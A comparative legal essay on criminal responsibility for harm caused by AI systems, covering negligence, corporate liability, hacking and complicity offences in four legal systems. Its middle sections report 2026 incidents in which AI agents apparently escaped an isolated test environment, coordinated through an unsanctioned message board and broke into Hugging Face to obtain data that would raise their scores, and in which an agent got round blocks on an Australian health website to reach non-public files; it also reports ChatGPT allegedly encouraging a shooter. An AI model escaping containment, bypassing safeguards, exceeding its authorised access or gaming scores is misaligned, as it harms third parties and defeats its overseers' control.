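# Criminal responsibility for harm caused by AI systems: how legal traditions assign it

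## What a prosecutor has to prove, and two cases to test the law on

Criminal responsibility for harm caused by AI systems concerns which people and companies a state may punish when such a system kills someone, breaks into a computer or helps a user commit a crime. The system itself cannot be tried because it has no legal personality, though some scholars would change that. Gless and Whalen-Bridge (2024), in *Human–Robot Interactions and Substantive Law*, list who might be held responsible instead: those who built or programmed the machine, those who supervised or used it, and in some legal systems a company. Responsibility is harder to assign when nobody intended the harm than when someone deliberately uses an AI system to commit a crime, because in the second case the system is a tool, much as a gun is.

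A prosecutor first needs an offence whose definition fits what happened. The prosecutor must then prove that a particular person was at fault, such as an engineer, an operator (whoever puts the system to use and is supposed to supervise it) or a user. The next step is to find a rule that makes the company answerable or, in countries that do not convict companies, to seek a fine instead. Directors and senior officers come last, because the case against them often depends on what the earlier steps revealed about who knew what. The chance of success at each step also affects how much reason a developer (the company that builds or trains the system) has to spend on safety beforehand.

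### Conduct, causation and state of mind

Most serious offences have three parts. The first is conduct, which can be an act or a failure to act. A failure to act counts only if the person had a legal duty to act. A parent who lets their child starve commits a crime, but a stranger who walks past a hungry child usually does not. The duty requirement matters for AI because the complaint is often that someone did not repair, monitor or switch off a system.

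The second part is causation, which the prosecutor must prove for offences defined by a result, such as a death. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission, the official law-reform body for England and Wales, sets out the two tests that English law applies. The harm must not have occurred but for the defendant's conduct, and it must have been a reasonably foreseeable consequence of that conduct. A defendant can also argue that an unconnected event broke the chain of causation. Offences that require no result do not raise the question of causation. Breaking into a computer, for instance, is normally complete once the intruder is in.

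Machine learning makes both tests harder to meet. If nobody can reconstruct why a system did what it did, a prosecutor will struggle to show that better training would have prevented it, and the defence can argue that the output was unforeseeable. Whether the harm was foreseeable depends largely on how broadly one describes it. The Law Commission imagines a household robot that passes an enormous number of tests and then, for reasons nobody can discover, injures an infant while cleaning. Nobody could have predicted that incident, but it is foreseeable that a machine moving about a home might somehow hurt a child, and the English law of negligence requires no more foreseeability than that. The example comes from private law, where a claimant has to prove the facts only on the balance of probabilities, whereas a prosecutor has to prove them beyond reasonable doubt. Sachoulidou, in *AI Systems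 and Criminal Liability*, describes a further difficulty, the "problem of many hands": so many people and departments shape a system that it may be impossible to single out the mistake that mattered.

The third part is the mental element, the state of mind that the offence requires. Lawyers rank these states from least to most blameworthy, and a roofer clearing old tiles from a house could act with any of them.

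| Rung | State of mind | The roofer |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Fails to take the care the law demands against a foreseeable harm | Throws tiles into the lane below without thinking that people use it |
| Recklessness | Knowingly takes an unjustified risk | Knows people use the lane, throws anyway and hopes nobody comes |
| Conditional intent (*dolus eventualis*) | Foresees the result and accepts it | Realises a tile may well kill someone and carries on, reconciled to that |
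| Knowledge | Is practically certain of the result | Tips a full load onto a crowded market stall because it is the quickest way down |
| Purpose | Wants the result | Aims at a rival |

Some offences, called strict-liability offences, require no mental element. Some legal systems punish negligence only when it is gross, meaning that the conduct falls far below the standard of a careful person.

No country uses all five rungs in quite this form. The *Model Penal Code*, a template from which many US states have borrowed, uses four states of mind, as *The Essence of Culpability* explains. These are purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence, with no separate category for conditional intent. The code defines recklessness as consciously disregarding "a substantial and unjustifiable risk". German law has no such category. According to the Max Planck Institute's *Rücksichtslosigkeit*, a project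 on whether Germany should have a middle category, German doctrine sorts all deliberate risk-taking into either conditional intent or "conscious negligence", in which someone sees the danger and trusts that it will not come about.

The roofer who hopes nobody comes is reckless in England but only negligent in Germany. If he accepts that someone may die, a German court can convict him of an intentional killing, while an English lawyer would ordinarily still call him reckless. The difference depends on his inner attitude, which leaves little evidence, and the Max Planck Institute notes that German courts have trouble proving it. Companies that write down their risk assessments may leave more evidence of their attitude.

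### How companies came to be guilty, in some places

The word "reckless" is one thing that separates common-law from civil-law countries. Common-law countries, chiefly England, the United States and former British colonies, built much of their criminal law from judges' decisions. Civil-law countries, which include most of continental Europe and Latin America, work from codes and the scholarly doctrine around them. ("Civil law" here does not mean civil suits for damages.) The two groups no longer divide clearly over whether companies can be convicted, though for a long time common-law countries generally convicted them and civil-law countries generally did not.

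Under the old maxim *societas delinquere non potest*, a company could not commit a crime. Guilt was personal, and a company had no mind to form an intent and no body to imprison. English judges long took a similar view. Brickey (1982), in *Corporate Criminal Accountability*, attributes part of their reluctance to Chief Justice Holt's remark in 1701 that a corporation "is not indictable" although its members are. The law report gives no facts or context for the remark, but later judges cited it with approval. There was also a practical obstacle, because an accused had to appear in person at the assizes, the travelling criminal courts, and a company could not.

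Cases about bridges and railways gradually weakened the rule. English courts had long held towns and parishes liable for failing to repair roads and bridges, and in 1842 they allowed the indictment of a railway company that had not built arches a statute required. Four years later, another railway company was prosecuted for cutting through a highway and leaving debris on it. Lord Denman thought it a "startling incongruity" that a company should answer for what it failed to do but not for what it did, and the court held the company liable. Denman still said a company could not commit perjury or crimes of violence, because such crimes come from a corrupted mind. English courts did not clearly extend corporate guilt to offences with a mental element until the twentieth century. Two important cases came in 1944, one about fuel rationing and the other about conspiracy to defraud.

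American courts moved faster. By 1834 a New York court considered it settled that a corporation could be indicted for neglecting a public duty, in a case against the city of Albany for letting a river basin fill with mud and dead animals. Smith (2022) dates the outright end of the old rule to 1909, when the Supreme Court decided *New York Central*, a case against a railway. Hasnas (2022) objects that state courts had convicted companies long before, citing two newspaper companies in a Massachusetts contempt case of 1899. But Smith allows for earlier exceptions, such as public nuisance, and both treat the 1909 decision as a turning point, though for Hasnas it was one in federal law.

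Continental Europe adopted corporate criminal liability later and unevenly. Brickey wrote in 1982 that civil-law countries generally did not recognise it, although the Netherlands had already put it in its criminal code. *Emergence and Convergence* (Pieth and Ivory, 2011) describes two waves of adoption. In the decades after the Second World War, worry about industrial hazards and damage to public health led Belgium, Denmark and France to adopt it. From 1989, a series of treaties on corruption, organised crime and the financing of terrorism pushed many more countries to do so, among them Austria, Poland and Switzerland. The treaties typically required effective sanctions against companies, but these did not have to be criminal.

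That choice is why civil-law countries are now divided. France, the Netherlands, Belgium and Switzerland convict companies under their criminal codes, while Germany and Italy penalise them through sanctions that are administrative in name. Germany mainly uses corporate fines under its Act on Regulatory Offences. A draft law that would have gone further lapsed in 2021 when the governing coalition could not agree on it. *Zur Geschichte und Theorie der Verbandsstrafbarkeit*, a comparative history, finds that both England and Germany widely punished corporate bodies from the Middle Ages on and that the practice never wholly vanished in either, so the history is not simply one of two traditions moving apart.

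The case for corporate guilt is mostly practical. Pieth and Ivory point out that the individual wrongdoer can be impossible to find in a decentralised company with complicated procedures, and that punishing one junior employee seems inadequate when the company's own practices were to blame. The main objections, which Weigend reports in *Forms of Robot Liability*, are objections of principle. They are that a company can neither act nor make moral judgments, and that a fine falls on shareholders, creditors and employees who did nothing wrong. Weigend accepts much of this, calls corporate guilt a product of pragmatism and treats the choice as one of policy. The objection about innocent shareholders seems the weaker defence of the German position, because an administrative fine falls on the same people.

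### Two ways to make a company answer

Whatever a country calls the penalty, it needs a rule for when events inside a company count as the company's own wrongdoing. Such rules take two basic forms.

Under derivative liability, a human has to commit the offence first. The law then attributes that person's act and state of mind to the company. Countries differ over whose offence counts. The US federal rule, *respondeat superior*, covers any employee who acts within the job and partly for the company's benefit. The older English rule, the identification doctrine, covers only the company's "directing mind and will", which in practice means a few directors and senior managers. The Law Commission's *Corporate criminal liability* notes the perverse result that small firms are easier to convict than large ones, where responsibility for decisions is spread out. Parliament began to loosen the rule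 in 2023 for certain economic offences.

Organisational fault does not require a guilty individual. The company is liable because it was badly run, for example because it had no proper checks or tolerated habits that made the offence likely. A statute can combine this design with the derivative one. According to Weigend, Austrian law makes a company liable when a manager commits an offence on its behalf or in breach of its duties. The company is also liable when an employee does so and management could have prevented the offence, or made it much harder, through proper diligence. This second ground depends on management's failings but still requires an employee's unlawful act, so it departs only partly from the derivative design.

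Derivative liability is harder to apply when software acts without instructions, because there may be no human offender. English law makes it a crime to mislead investors with statements one knows to be false or is reckless about. The Law Commission gives the example of a company that lets an AI system write to its investors. The system learns that false statements sell better, and no employee reads the letters before they go out. If a salesman had written them, he would be guilty and the company might be too. Here, nobody knew of any false statement, so the prosecution would have to prove recklessness, meaning that someone relevant was aware the system might send falsehoods and unreasonably took that risk. The Law Commission thinks this may be difficult to prove. It would be less difficult after the first complaint from an investor, so the case would depend heavily on what the company had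 already seen its system do.

Weigend reaches a similar view on theoretical grounds. A machine's actions lack the quality of a blameworthy human decision, so there is no guilt to pass on to the company. The law could attribute the harmful event alone to the company, but that would be liability without fault, which conflicts with European ideas of criminal justice. Organisational fault fits better, since a company that deploys a system without making sure it works properly has failed to do its own job. But to call an organisation defective, a court has to know what a sound one would have done, and Sachoulidou observes that there are still few rules on the care required in developing and monitoring AI.

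It may also be right to find nobody guilty. The Law Commission points out that plenty of harm caused by people leads to no conviction either. Sachoulidou would rather accept a gap in criminal responsibility than convict someone on a simplified notion of causation.

### The car case and the agent case

Two invented cases make it possible to compare countries on the same facts.

In the car case, a driverless car kills a pedestrian. An executive of the company had received a written warning that the software misses people crossing in the dark, and had postponed a fix. The fix would have cost 30 million euros, or 0.15 per cent of the company's annual turnover of 20 billion euros. The company both developed and operates the car, so it cannot blame a supplier.

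The conduct is either an omission (not repairing the software) or an act (keeping the cars on the road at night). To prove causation, the prosecutor has to show that the fix would have been in place by the day of the accident and would have made the car stop for this pedestrian. The written warning puts the executive's mental state above the lowest level of fault. An English or American court would ask whether the risk was unjustified, and the price of the fix is directly relevant to that question. A German court would have to decide whether the executive trusted that nobody would die or accepted that someone might.

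The second version of the car case differs only in that the warning stopped at a team leader and no executive saw it. Under derivative liability, the company may still be liable if the law counts every employee's fault and the team leader committed an offence, but it may escape liability if the law counts only the fault of top management. Under organisational fault, the court would ask why a warning about people dying never got past the team leader.

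In the agent case, the same company is testing AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, for example by writing and running programs. The agents break into another firm's servers and copy data. Nobody ordered or wanted this, but staff had recorded one earlier break-in by such agents.

A human intruder who did the same would plainly be a criminal. Here the software did what looks like a crime, and the humans merely started a test and let it run. The earlier break-in is the prosecutor's best fact, because after it the company's staff could hardly call a second one unforeseeable. But it is doubtful that it proves a more culpable state of mind than negligence. Sachoulidou cites the German scholar Susanne Beck, who argues that general awareness that a system might do damage may not be enough for intent. Knowing of one recorded incident is more specific than general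 awareness, but it still falls well short of knowing that these agents would enter those servers. The facts suggest negligence, or recklessness if the people who chose to go on testing knew of the recorded incident. The prosecutor then needs an offence that can be committed negligently or recklessly.

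## Finding an offence that fits harm nobody intended

The same careless decision can be a serious crime if a pedestrian dies and no crime if software copies a stranger's files, because the offences are defined differently. US, English, German and French law all treat killing as grave enough to punish people who meant no harm. Their hacking offences, and their rules on helping with someone else's crime, mostly apply only to people who knew what they were doing.

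The table gives the least culpable state of mind that will normally support the conviction of an individual.

| | Death or injury | Computer intrusion | Helping a user's crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Gross negligence for a death in many states (Model Penal Code § 210.4) | Intentional access without authorisation (18 U.S.C. § 1030) | Intent that the crime be committed (18 U.S.C. § 2; Florida Statutes § 777.011) |
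| England | Gross negligence for a death (common law); foresight of some harm for an injury (Offences against the Person Act 1861, s. 20) | Intent to gain access, knowing it is unauthorised (Computer Misuse Act 1990, s. 1) | Intent to assist (Accessories and Abettors Act 1861, s. 8), or belief that the crime will happen (Serious Crime Act 2007, s. 45) |
| Germany | Ordinary negligence (Criminal Code §§ 222, 229) | Conditional intent (§§ 15, 202a) | Conditional intent (§ 27) |
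| France | Negligence, but a more serious fault for indirect causes (Criminal Code arts. 121-3, 221-6, 222-19) | Entering or remaining, knowing one has no right to (art. 323-1) | Knowing assistance (art. 121-7) |

### Death and injury

Germany has the widest offences. Anyone who negligently causes a death faces up to five years in prison, and the negligence need not be gross. The parallel offence for injuries carries up to three years. French law starts from a similar position but protects individuals who caused the harm only indirectly, as most engineers and managers would have. They are guilty only if they deliberately broke a specific safety rule in a statute or regulation, or committed a serious fault that exposed others to a particularly grave risk they could not have been unaware of.

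In England, killing by gross negligence is manslaughter, an offence defined by case law rather than statute. There must have been a serious and obvious risk of death, so a foreseeable risk of injury is not enough. In the United States, the Model Penal Code treats a reckless killing as manslaughter and has a lesser offence of negligent homicide, which requires a gross departure from reasonable care. Most American homicide law is state law, and states differ in how much of the Code's approach they have adopted.

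Prosecutors in all four countries therefore have an offence to charge in the car case, and the remaining dispute is over whose negligence it was and how bad. But if the pedestrian had survived with a broken spine, a German prosecutor would use the negligent injury offence. England has no general crime of negligently injuring someone, so a prosecutor there would have to use road-traffic or workplace-safety law, or else prove that somebody foresaw harm, which the written warning would help to show. The Model Penal Code punishes negligent injury only when the defendant used a deadly weapon, and otherwise requires at least recklessness.

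### Two intrusions that nobody ordered

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack, and the agents had escaped from a test environment that was supposed to be isolated, according to the law firm DWT (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, later reported that more than 1,200 agents had coordinated through an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had carried out the attack. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) describes a civil complaint alleging that the company ran the hacking tests without the classifiers meant to stop high-risk cyber activity, and that the agents broke in to get data that would improve their scores.

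The Australian incident began with a more innocent task. In June 2026 OpenAI's models were looking up answers to questions about Australia for an internal evaluation and ran into blocks on a public website for Medicare statistics. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told reporters that an agent found a way round the blocks, reached non-public files and wrote files to an internal server (ABC News, *'Extreme concern': OpenAI agent hacked Australian public health website, prime minister says*, 2026). OpenAI said that the agent had accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that it had found no evidence of access to patient records. The company discovered the intrusion in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. A spokesperson said its models "took actions we did not intend".

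Nobody has suggested that the harm was intended, which nearly rules out most hacking offences. But one incident was less surprising than the other, because a team that asks agents to hack with safeguards off has more reason to expect an escape than a team that asks them to look up health statistics.

### What the hacking statutes require

The main US statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986. Its broadest offence, in section 1030(a)(2), covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, or exceeds the access they have, and thereby obtains information. Another version of the offence covers recklessly causing damage through an intrusion, but the intrusion itself must still be intentional. A company that recklessly deploys its agents therefore does not commit that version either.

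English law has the same structure. Under section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act, the defendant must cause a computer to perform a function with intent to secure access, and must know that the access is unauthorised. The intent need not concern any particular machine. This helps in prosecuting a hacker who has no specific target, but does little in the case of a tester who intends agents to attack only the company's own practice servers, because the intended access is authorised. Section 3 also covers people who are reckless about impairing a computer, but they too must know that their act is unauthorised.

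Section 202a of the German Criminal Code punishes people who overcome a security barrier and so gain unauthorised access to protected data for themselves or someone else. The offence has no negligent version, but it requires only conditional intent, which makes it wider than its American and English counterparts.

The French offence, Article 323-1, covers fraudulently remaining in a system as well as entering it. If staff notice that their agents are inside another firm's servers and let the run continue, their original lack of intent may no longer protect them.

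### Does a company know after the third break-in?

The American dispute is about how broadly the CFAA applies. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026 that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published accounts of the Hugging Face incident would produce something like an indictment with a confession attached. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) presents that remark alongside the view of Leonard Bailey, a former head of the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer-crime section, who would not turn to a CFAA charge under the current statute.

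Ohm's substitution of an employee for the agent illustrates the gap but does not close it, because it supplies the one element that is missing, a person who meant to get in. Ohm seems to accept this. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Ohm said at the same hearing that the need to prove intent, a standard written for human perpetrators, could limit the use of hacking law. The Justice Department's charging policy also requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant was aware, at the time, of the facts that made the access unauthorised. As far as public accounts show, no human at OpenAI was aware of any access to Hugging Face when the run began.

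Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, told Johnson that this defence works only once. The first company whose agents broke out could say it had not known they could. After a second, third or fourth incident, Kajunju argues, a further one is at least "knowing".

The argument has some force but faces several difficulties, including the wording of the Act. In 1986 Congress replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" in section 1030(a)(2) to exclude careless and mistaken access from the offence. Proof of knowledge might therefore not be enough.

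An incident can serve as a warning only once people at the company know about it. OpenAI did not find the June intrusion in Australia until August, after it had disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so that intrusion cannot have served as a warning. Kajunju's argument fits the next break-in better than the ones already reported.

Knowing that something happens is also different from knowing that it will happen this time. Suppose, with invented figures, that one test run in a thousand ends in a break-in and that a company carries out ten thousand runs a year. At least one break-in that year is then practically certain, but a break-in on any given run is very unlikely. Criminal courts normally ask about the particular act in the charge. A construction firm that knows workers tend to die on large projects does not, for that reason alone, knowingly kill the worker who falls. On this view, repeated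 incidents are strong evidence of recklessness but weak evidence of knowledge, unless break-ins become so frequent that one is the expected outcome of any given run.

US courts accept wilful blindness as a substitute for knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the Supreme Court described it as believing that a fact is highly probable and taking deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A company that switched off its logs after the first incident might meet that description, though one that records and investigates incidents is much less likely to.

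Kajunju's argument fits German conditional intent better. Earlier incidents are strong evidence of the foresight it requires, because the people in charge need only have seen a real possibility of another break-in. They must also have accepted that possibility, even if they did not want it to happen, and whether they did depends on how they responded to the earlier incidents. If they rebuilt the test environment and had outsiders attack it, they could credibly say that they trusted it to hold. That would be conscious negligence, which section 202a does not punish. If they changed nothing because the next model was due, a court could infer that they had accepted another break-in for the sake of the schedule.

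The acceptance must also exist while the person can still avoid the harm. In 2018 Germany's Federal Court of Justice overturned the murder convictions of two Berlin street racers, partly because the trial court had dated their intent to a moment when they could no longer avoid the crash. A retrial again convicted the driver who hit the victim's car of murder, and the Federal Court upheld that conviction in 2020. For an AI developer, the relevant moment is the decision to start or continue a run. What staff thought when they later read the incident report proves little about their intent during that run, but may be important evidence if they start another.

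Mills (2026) reports in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* that no criminal charges had been brought over these incidents by 13 October 2026. California's attorney general had opened an inquiry two weeks earlier. Mills also reports that a presidential order of June 2026 directed the Justice Department to prioritise cases in which AI agents are used to access data unlawfully. The order appears to concern people who deliberately use agents to break into computers, which the CFAA already covers.

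### A civil suit that borrows a hacking offence

A civil court may be the first to consider these questions. On 29 September 2026 Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a New York non-profit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face incident, seeking an injunction but no damages. The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a plaintiff base a claim on breaches of other statutes, including the state's criminal hacking law. That law punishes people who knowingly and without permission access a computer or cause someone or something else to access it, so the court may have to decide what "knowingly" means when an AI agent accessed the computer.

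The complaint makes two allegations about knowledge, according to Lotz (2026) in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. The first is that the agents themselves accessed Hugging Face "knowingly", and the second is that employees or officers caused the access with actual knowledge or in wilful blindness. To accept the first, a court would have to treat a state of the software as a state of mind and then attribute it to the company. The second is conventional and depends on evidence. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

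The plaintiffs also cite AB 316, a California law signed in 2025, which bars defendants in civil cases from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still contest causation and foreseeability, however, and the plaintiff must still prove knowledge where the underlying offence requires it. Extending the rule to criminal trials would change little, because OpenAI could still argue that the prosecution had failed to prove what any human knew, without claiming that the agents acted alone.

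### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have proposed changing the offence. Their AI Agent Accountability Act would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and create separate criminal and civil liability for operators and developers.

An operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss. It is unclear from the summaries by Mills and others whether the agent or the operator must be reckless. Software has no state of mind that the law recognises, so the provision makes more sense if the operator must be reckless, aware of the danger but running the agent anyway.

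The test for developers is less demanding. A developer would be liable for failing to put reasonable safeguards in place when it knew, or had reason to know, what its system could do. "Had reason to know" is wording typical of negligence. According to Roll Call, Hawley first spoke of "reckless design", so the published version appears to go further than the original outline. The Taiwanese report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) adds that both the US and state attorneys general could bring cases.

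For a leading developer, the knowledge part of this test would rarely be in dispute, since such companies test their models for hacking ability. Declining to test would not help, because a company that ought to have tested had reason to know. The outcome would depend almost entirely on whether the safeguards were reasonable, and juries would have little settled practice yet to judge them against. That is a real objection to a criminal statute, because people should be able to tell in advance what it forbids. It is a weaker objection to the civil half of the bill, since civil courts have always worked out reasonable care case by case. The difficulty is greater for models whose weights anyone can download, because users can remove the safeguards after release.

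Bailey doubts that amending the CFAA would help, for the different reason that laws of this kind are supposed to be technology-neutral. Several Republican senators at the September hearing worried more broadly that regulation would slow American companies in their competition with China. Ohm would go further than the sponsors in one respect, by making developers and deployers strictly liable where an AI-related cyber incident causes death or serious physical injury, according to LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*. Liability under that proposal would again depend on the kind of harm.

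The bill is not law. The first reports even disagree about whether the senators had formally introduced it. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, wrote on 1 October that they had, while LaCasse wrote the next day of plans to do so. Hawley's own press release, carried by Targeted News Service, used the word "announced". Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to start again. (Senator Mark Warner's similarly named AI AGENT Act, introduced in July, is a different bill.)

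### Helping a user commit a crime

When a user commits a crime with a chatbot's help, the user plainly meant harm, but it is difficult to connect the company with the user's plan. Florida is testing this after a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, which ChatGPT allegedly encouraged. The state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, began an investigation of OpenAI and later widened it to possible criminal charges. He also filed a civil case on 1 June 2026 and in late September asked the court to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing its technology further. *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* (Rohrer, 2026) still referred only to "possible" criminal charges at that point, and no report of an indictment has followed.

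Section 777.011 of the Florida Statutes makes a person who aids, abets or counsels a crime guilty as if they had committed it. The state's standard jury instructions require a conscious intent that the crime be done, and some act or word meant to bring it about. A friend who discussed targets with the gunman, wanting the attack to happen, would meet that test. ChatGPT has no intent that a court could recognise, and OpenAI's employees presumably did not know the gunman existed. OpenAI already argues in a separate civil suit that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

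General awareness that some users are dangerous would not be enough. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), a civil case, the US Supreme Court held that social media companies had not aided a terrorist attack merely by failing to remove a group they knew was using their services. The plaintiffs had to show that the companies consciously and culpably participated in the attack, and a criminal court is unlikely to require less.

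The other three countries are somewhat more open to such a case, but all require that the helper knew something about the crime. English prosecutors can use the Serious Crime Act against someone who did not want the offence but believed that it would happen and that their act would help. French law requires knowing assistance, but an accomplice need not share the perpetrator's aim, as the Court of Cassation held in 2021 in the case of the cement maker Lafarge. That ruling may matter in the French investigation of X and its chatbot Grok. In Germany conditional intent is enough in principle, but the courts limit this rule for people who provide everyday services. A supplier who merely thinks it possible that a customer is planning a crime is normally not an accomplice, unless the customer's criminal purpose was so recognisable that the supplier in effect adopted it.

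If a safety reviewer had read the conversation, understood the plan and left the account open, the reviewer would have known about a particular crime, and prosecutors in France or Germany would have a credible case for complicity. In Florida, the prosecutor would still have to show that the reviewer wanted the shooting to happen.

Because people died, a Florida prosecutor could charge manslaughter by culpable negligence, which does not require proof of intent. But the defence would argue that the gunman's free decision to shoot broke the chain of causation.

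By proposing new criminal penalties on 8 September 2026, Uthmeier in effect admitted that existing law may not be enough. WFSU News' *Florida's attorney general seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes* (2026) says the penalties would apply to companies whose AI products aid or abet crimes. If the new offence keeps the ordinary meaning of "abet", it will add little, because it will still require intent, which is missing in these cases. If a product's output is enough to establish guilt, a company could be guilty of helping with a murder even though it took every reasonable precaution. Espy (2026), in *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes*, reports that Uthmeier wants companies to answer for how they design and control the technology, which would fit a third version, an offence of negligent design. That offence would be easier to justify,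 provided the statute set out what careful design requires.

### The offences applied to the agent case

In the agent case, nobody died and no user was planning anything, so only the intrusion offences are available. The CFAA charge probably fails because staff intended to run a test, and one recorded break-in does not prove that they intended to enter the other firm's servers. Wilful blindness is no easier to prove, since somebody recorded the first incident. An English prosecutor would face the same problem proving intent under section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act.

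A German prosecutor has a case worth investigating. The record of the break-in shows that the people who read it recognised the danger, so the investigation would focus on what they changed before the next run. If they changed nothing, conditional intent is arguable, though one earlier incident is weak evidence that anyone accepted the risk of another. A French prosecutor would try to establish when staff first noticed the intrusion and how long they let it continue.

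The company would be in much greater difficulty under the Hawley-Murphy bill. It is both developer and operator, and the record of the first break-in would show that it had reason to know what its agents could do, so the trial would focus on its safeguards.

Suppose that the servers belonged to a hospital, and that the agents shut down a ward's monitoring system and a patient died. The staff's decisions and knowledge are the same as before. A German prosecutor could charge negligent homicide without proving that anyone accepted the break-in, and would mainly have to show that a death of this kind was foreseeable. An English prosecutor could consider manslaughter, but would have to show that a serious and obvious risk of death was foreseeable when the test began, which is doubtful if the agents had never had contact with a hospital's systems before.

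## Proving the fault of engineers, operators and users

All four countries have an offence that fits the car case, but a prosecutor has to charge a particular person and prove that this person owed a duty of care and breached it, that a death was foreseeable, and that the breach caused the death. In the two best-known American cases so far, prosecutors obtained a conviction only against the person in the driver's seat.

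### How careless is criminal

A duty of care can come from a job, a contract or a statute, or from having created the danger. A safety driver has this duty because the job is to watch the road. An engineer's duty covers less than the safety of the whole car. Marta Bo, writing in the collection introduced by Gless and Whalen-Bridge, would limit programmers' responsibility to risks within their own function. A programmer who wrote the pedestrian-recognition code would not be responsible for a dashboard that failed to alert the driver.

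To decide whether there was a breach, a German court compares the defendant with a careful person in the same position, then considers whether the defendant could personally have done better. Germany's low threshold is less harsh in practice because prosecutors and courts can end less serious cases without a conviction in return for a payment.

To convict someone of gross negligence manslaughter, an English jury has to find the breach of duty so bad that it deserves to be called criminal. In the leading case, *Adomako* (1994), an anaesthetist was watching over a machine, much as a safety driver does, and failed for several minutes to notice that the tube carrying oxygen to his patient had come loose. The House of Lords upheld his manslaughter conviction.

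The 2017 decision in *Rose* protects some defendants who failed to check for a danger. An optometrist had not examined the back of a boy's eyes, where she would have seen signs of the condition that later killed him. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction because the risk of death must be obvious from what the defendant knew at the time, not from what an examination would have revealed.

Arizona, where the Uber case arose, follows the Model Penal Code closely. Under the Arizona Legislature's *13-105. Definitions*, failing to perceive a serious risk is criminal negligence only if the failure is a gross deviation from reasonable care.

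Causation is especially hard to prove when the breach was a failure to take a precaution. In 1957 Germany's Federal Court of Justice declined to hold a lorry driver responsible for the death of a cyclist he had overtaken far too closely. The cyclist was drunk and would probably have fallen under the wheels even if the driver had kept his distance. Defendants in AI cases can likewise argue that the harm would probably have occurred even if they had taken the precaution.

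### Four ways for negligence to fail

*Negligence Failures and Negligence Fixes* (Giannini and Kwik, 2023) examines cases in which an AI system has done harm but no one can be blamed under the ordinary elements of negligence. It attributes these failures to lack of foresight, generic risk, lack of control and the number of people involved.

Someone who drives with bad brakes knows roughly what may happen, but the owner of a driverless car has no reason to know that a reflection off a rooftop may briefly confuse the car, and its designers may not know either. A system that keeps learning after its release is even harder to predict. Giannini and Kwik cite an example from the philosopher Andreas Matthias, in which a robot pet learns that galloping saves battery power and runs into a child.

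The problem of generic risk arises when a defendant knew only that something might go wrong. Every machine fails sometimes, so if that knowledge were enough for guilt, every fatal malfunction would be a crime. Giannini and Kwik distinguish between foreseeing that a particular family may die, that the car may hit a pedestrian, and that something unspecified may happen. Legal systems differ over how specific the foresight must be, but a written warning that the software misses people crossing in the dark is specific enough almost anywhere.

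Lack of control mainly affects supervisors. People are poor at monitoring a machine when they rarely have to intervene, and even an alert person may need several seconds to take over. If the danger develops faster than that, the supervisor is formally in control but cannot act in time.

The last is the problem of many hands, since careless data labelling, a faulty sensor and a rushed board decision may cause a crash only in combination. The problem also arises outside AI. After 21 people died in a crush at the Love Parade music festival in Duisburg in 2010, German prosecutors charged ten employees of the city and the organiser, but the trial ended in 2020 without a conviction.

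An AI system's unpredictability helps a defendant less in disputing causation than in disputing foresight. In 1990 Germany's Federal Court of Justice largely upheld the convictions of managers whose company kept selling a leather spray after customers reported lung damage. Nobody could identify the harmful ingredient, but the court held that it was enough to prove that the spray had caused the injuries. By the same reasoning, a prosecutor need not explain what happened inside a neural network if the evidence rules out other causes. Engineers can also replay recorded sensor data through corrected software to test whether it would have prevented the harm, which is better evidence of what would have happened than is available in most homicide trials.

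The leather-spray case also shows that the duty of care continues after sale. Sachoulidou suggests that manufacturers of AI systems should have to monitor them after release, particularly when they send out updates. An update can make earlier test results obsolete, and the engineer who approved the original version may have had no part in the version that killed someone. A prosecutor therefore has to establish which version was running, who approved it and what reports had come in by then, which is easier with good records.

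These rules could reward ignorance. Giannini and Kwik cite Rebecca Williams, a law professor who told a House of Lords committee that people have an incentive not to find out what their systems are doing, so that they can deny responsibility. German negligence law partly removes that incentive, because failing to run an obvious test can itself be the breach, but the English rule in *Rose* leaves more of it in place.

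A Singapore government committee proposed a different solution in 2018. People with a computer program in their care would commit an offence, punishable by up to a year in prison, if the program was likely to hurt someone and they knowingly failed to take reasonable steps to prevent this. Giannini and Kwik criticise the draft because it also covers "annoyance to the public" and does not explain when a learning system is "likely" to do harm. The idea has some appeal if harm is defined more narrowly, because the prosecutor could focus on how people reacted to a danger instead of whether they should have predicted it.

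### Standards as evidence of care

To decide what a careful engineer would have done, a court will look for rules that existed beforehand. Sachoulidou expects the EU's AI Act to produce many more such rules, alongside technical standards from private bodies, and expects defendants to cite compliance as evidence that they acted lawfully. She notes the concern that industry helps write the standards and may care more about limiting its costs than about safety. The Act leaves most technical requirements for cars to vehicle-approval law, and its duties for other high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027 or August 2028.

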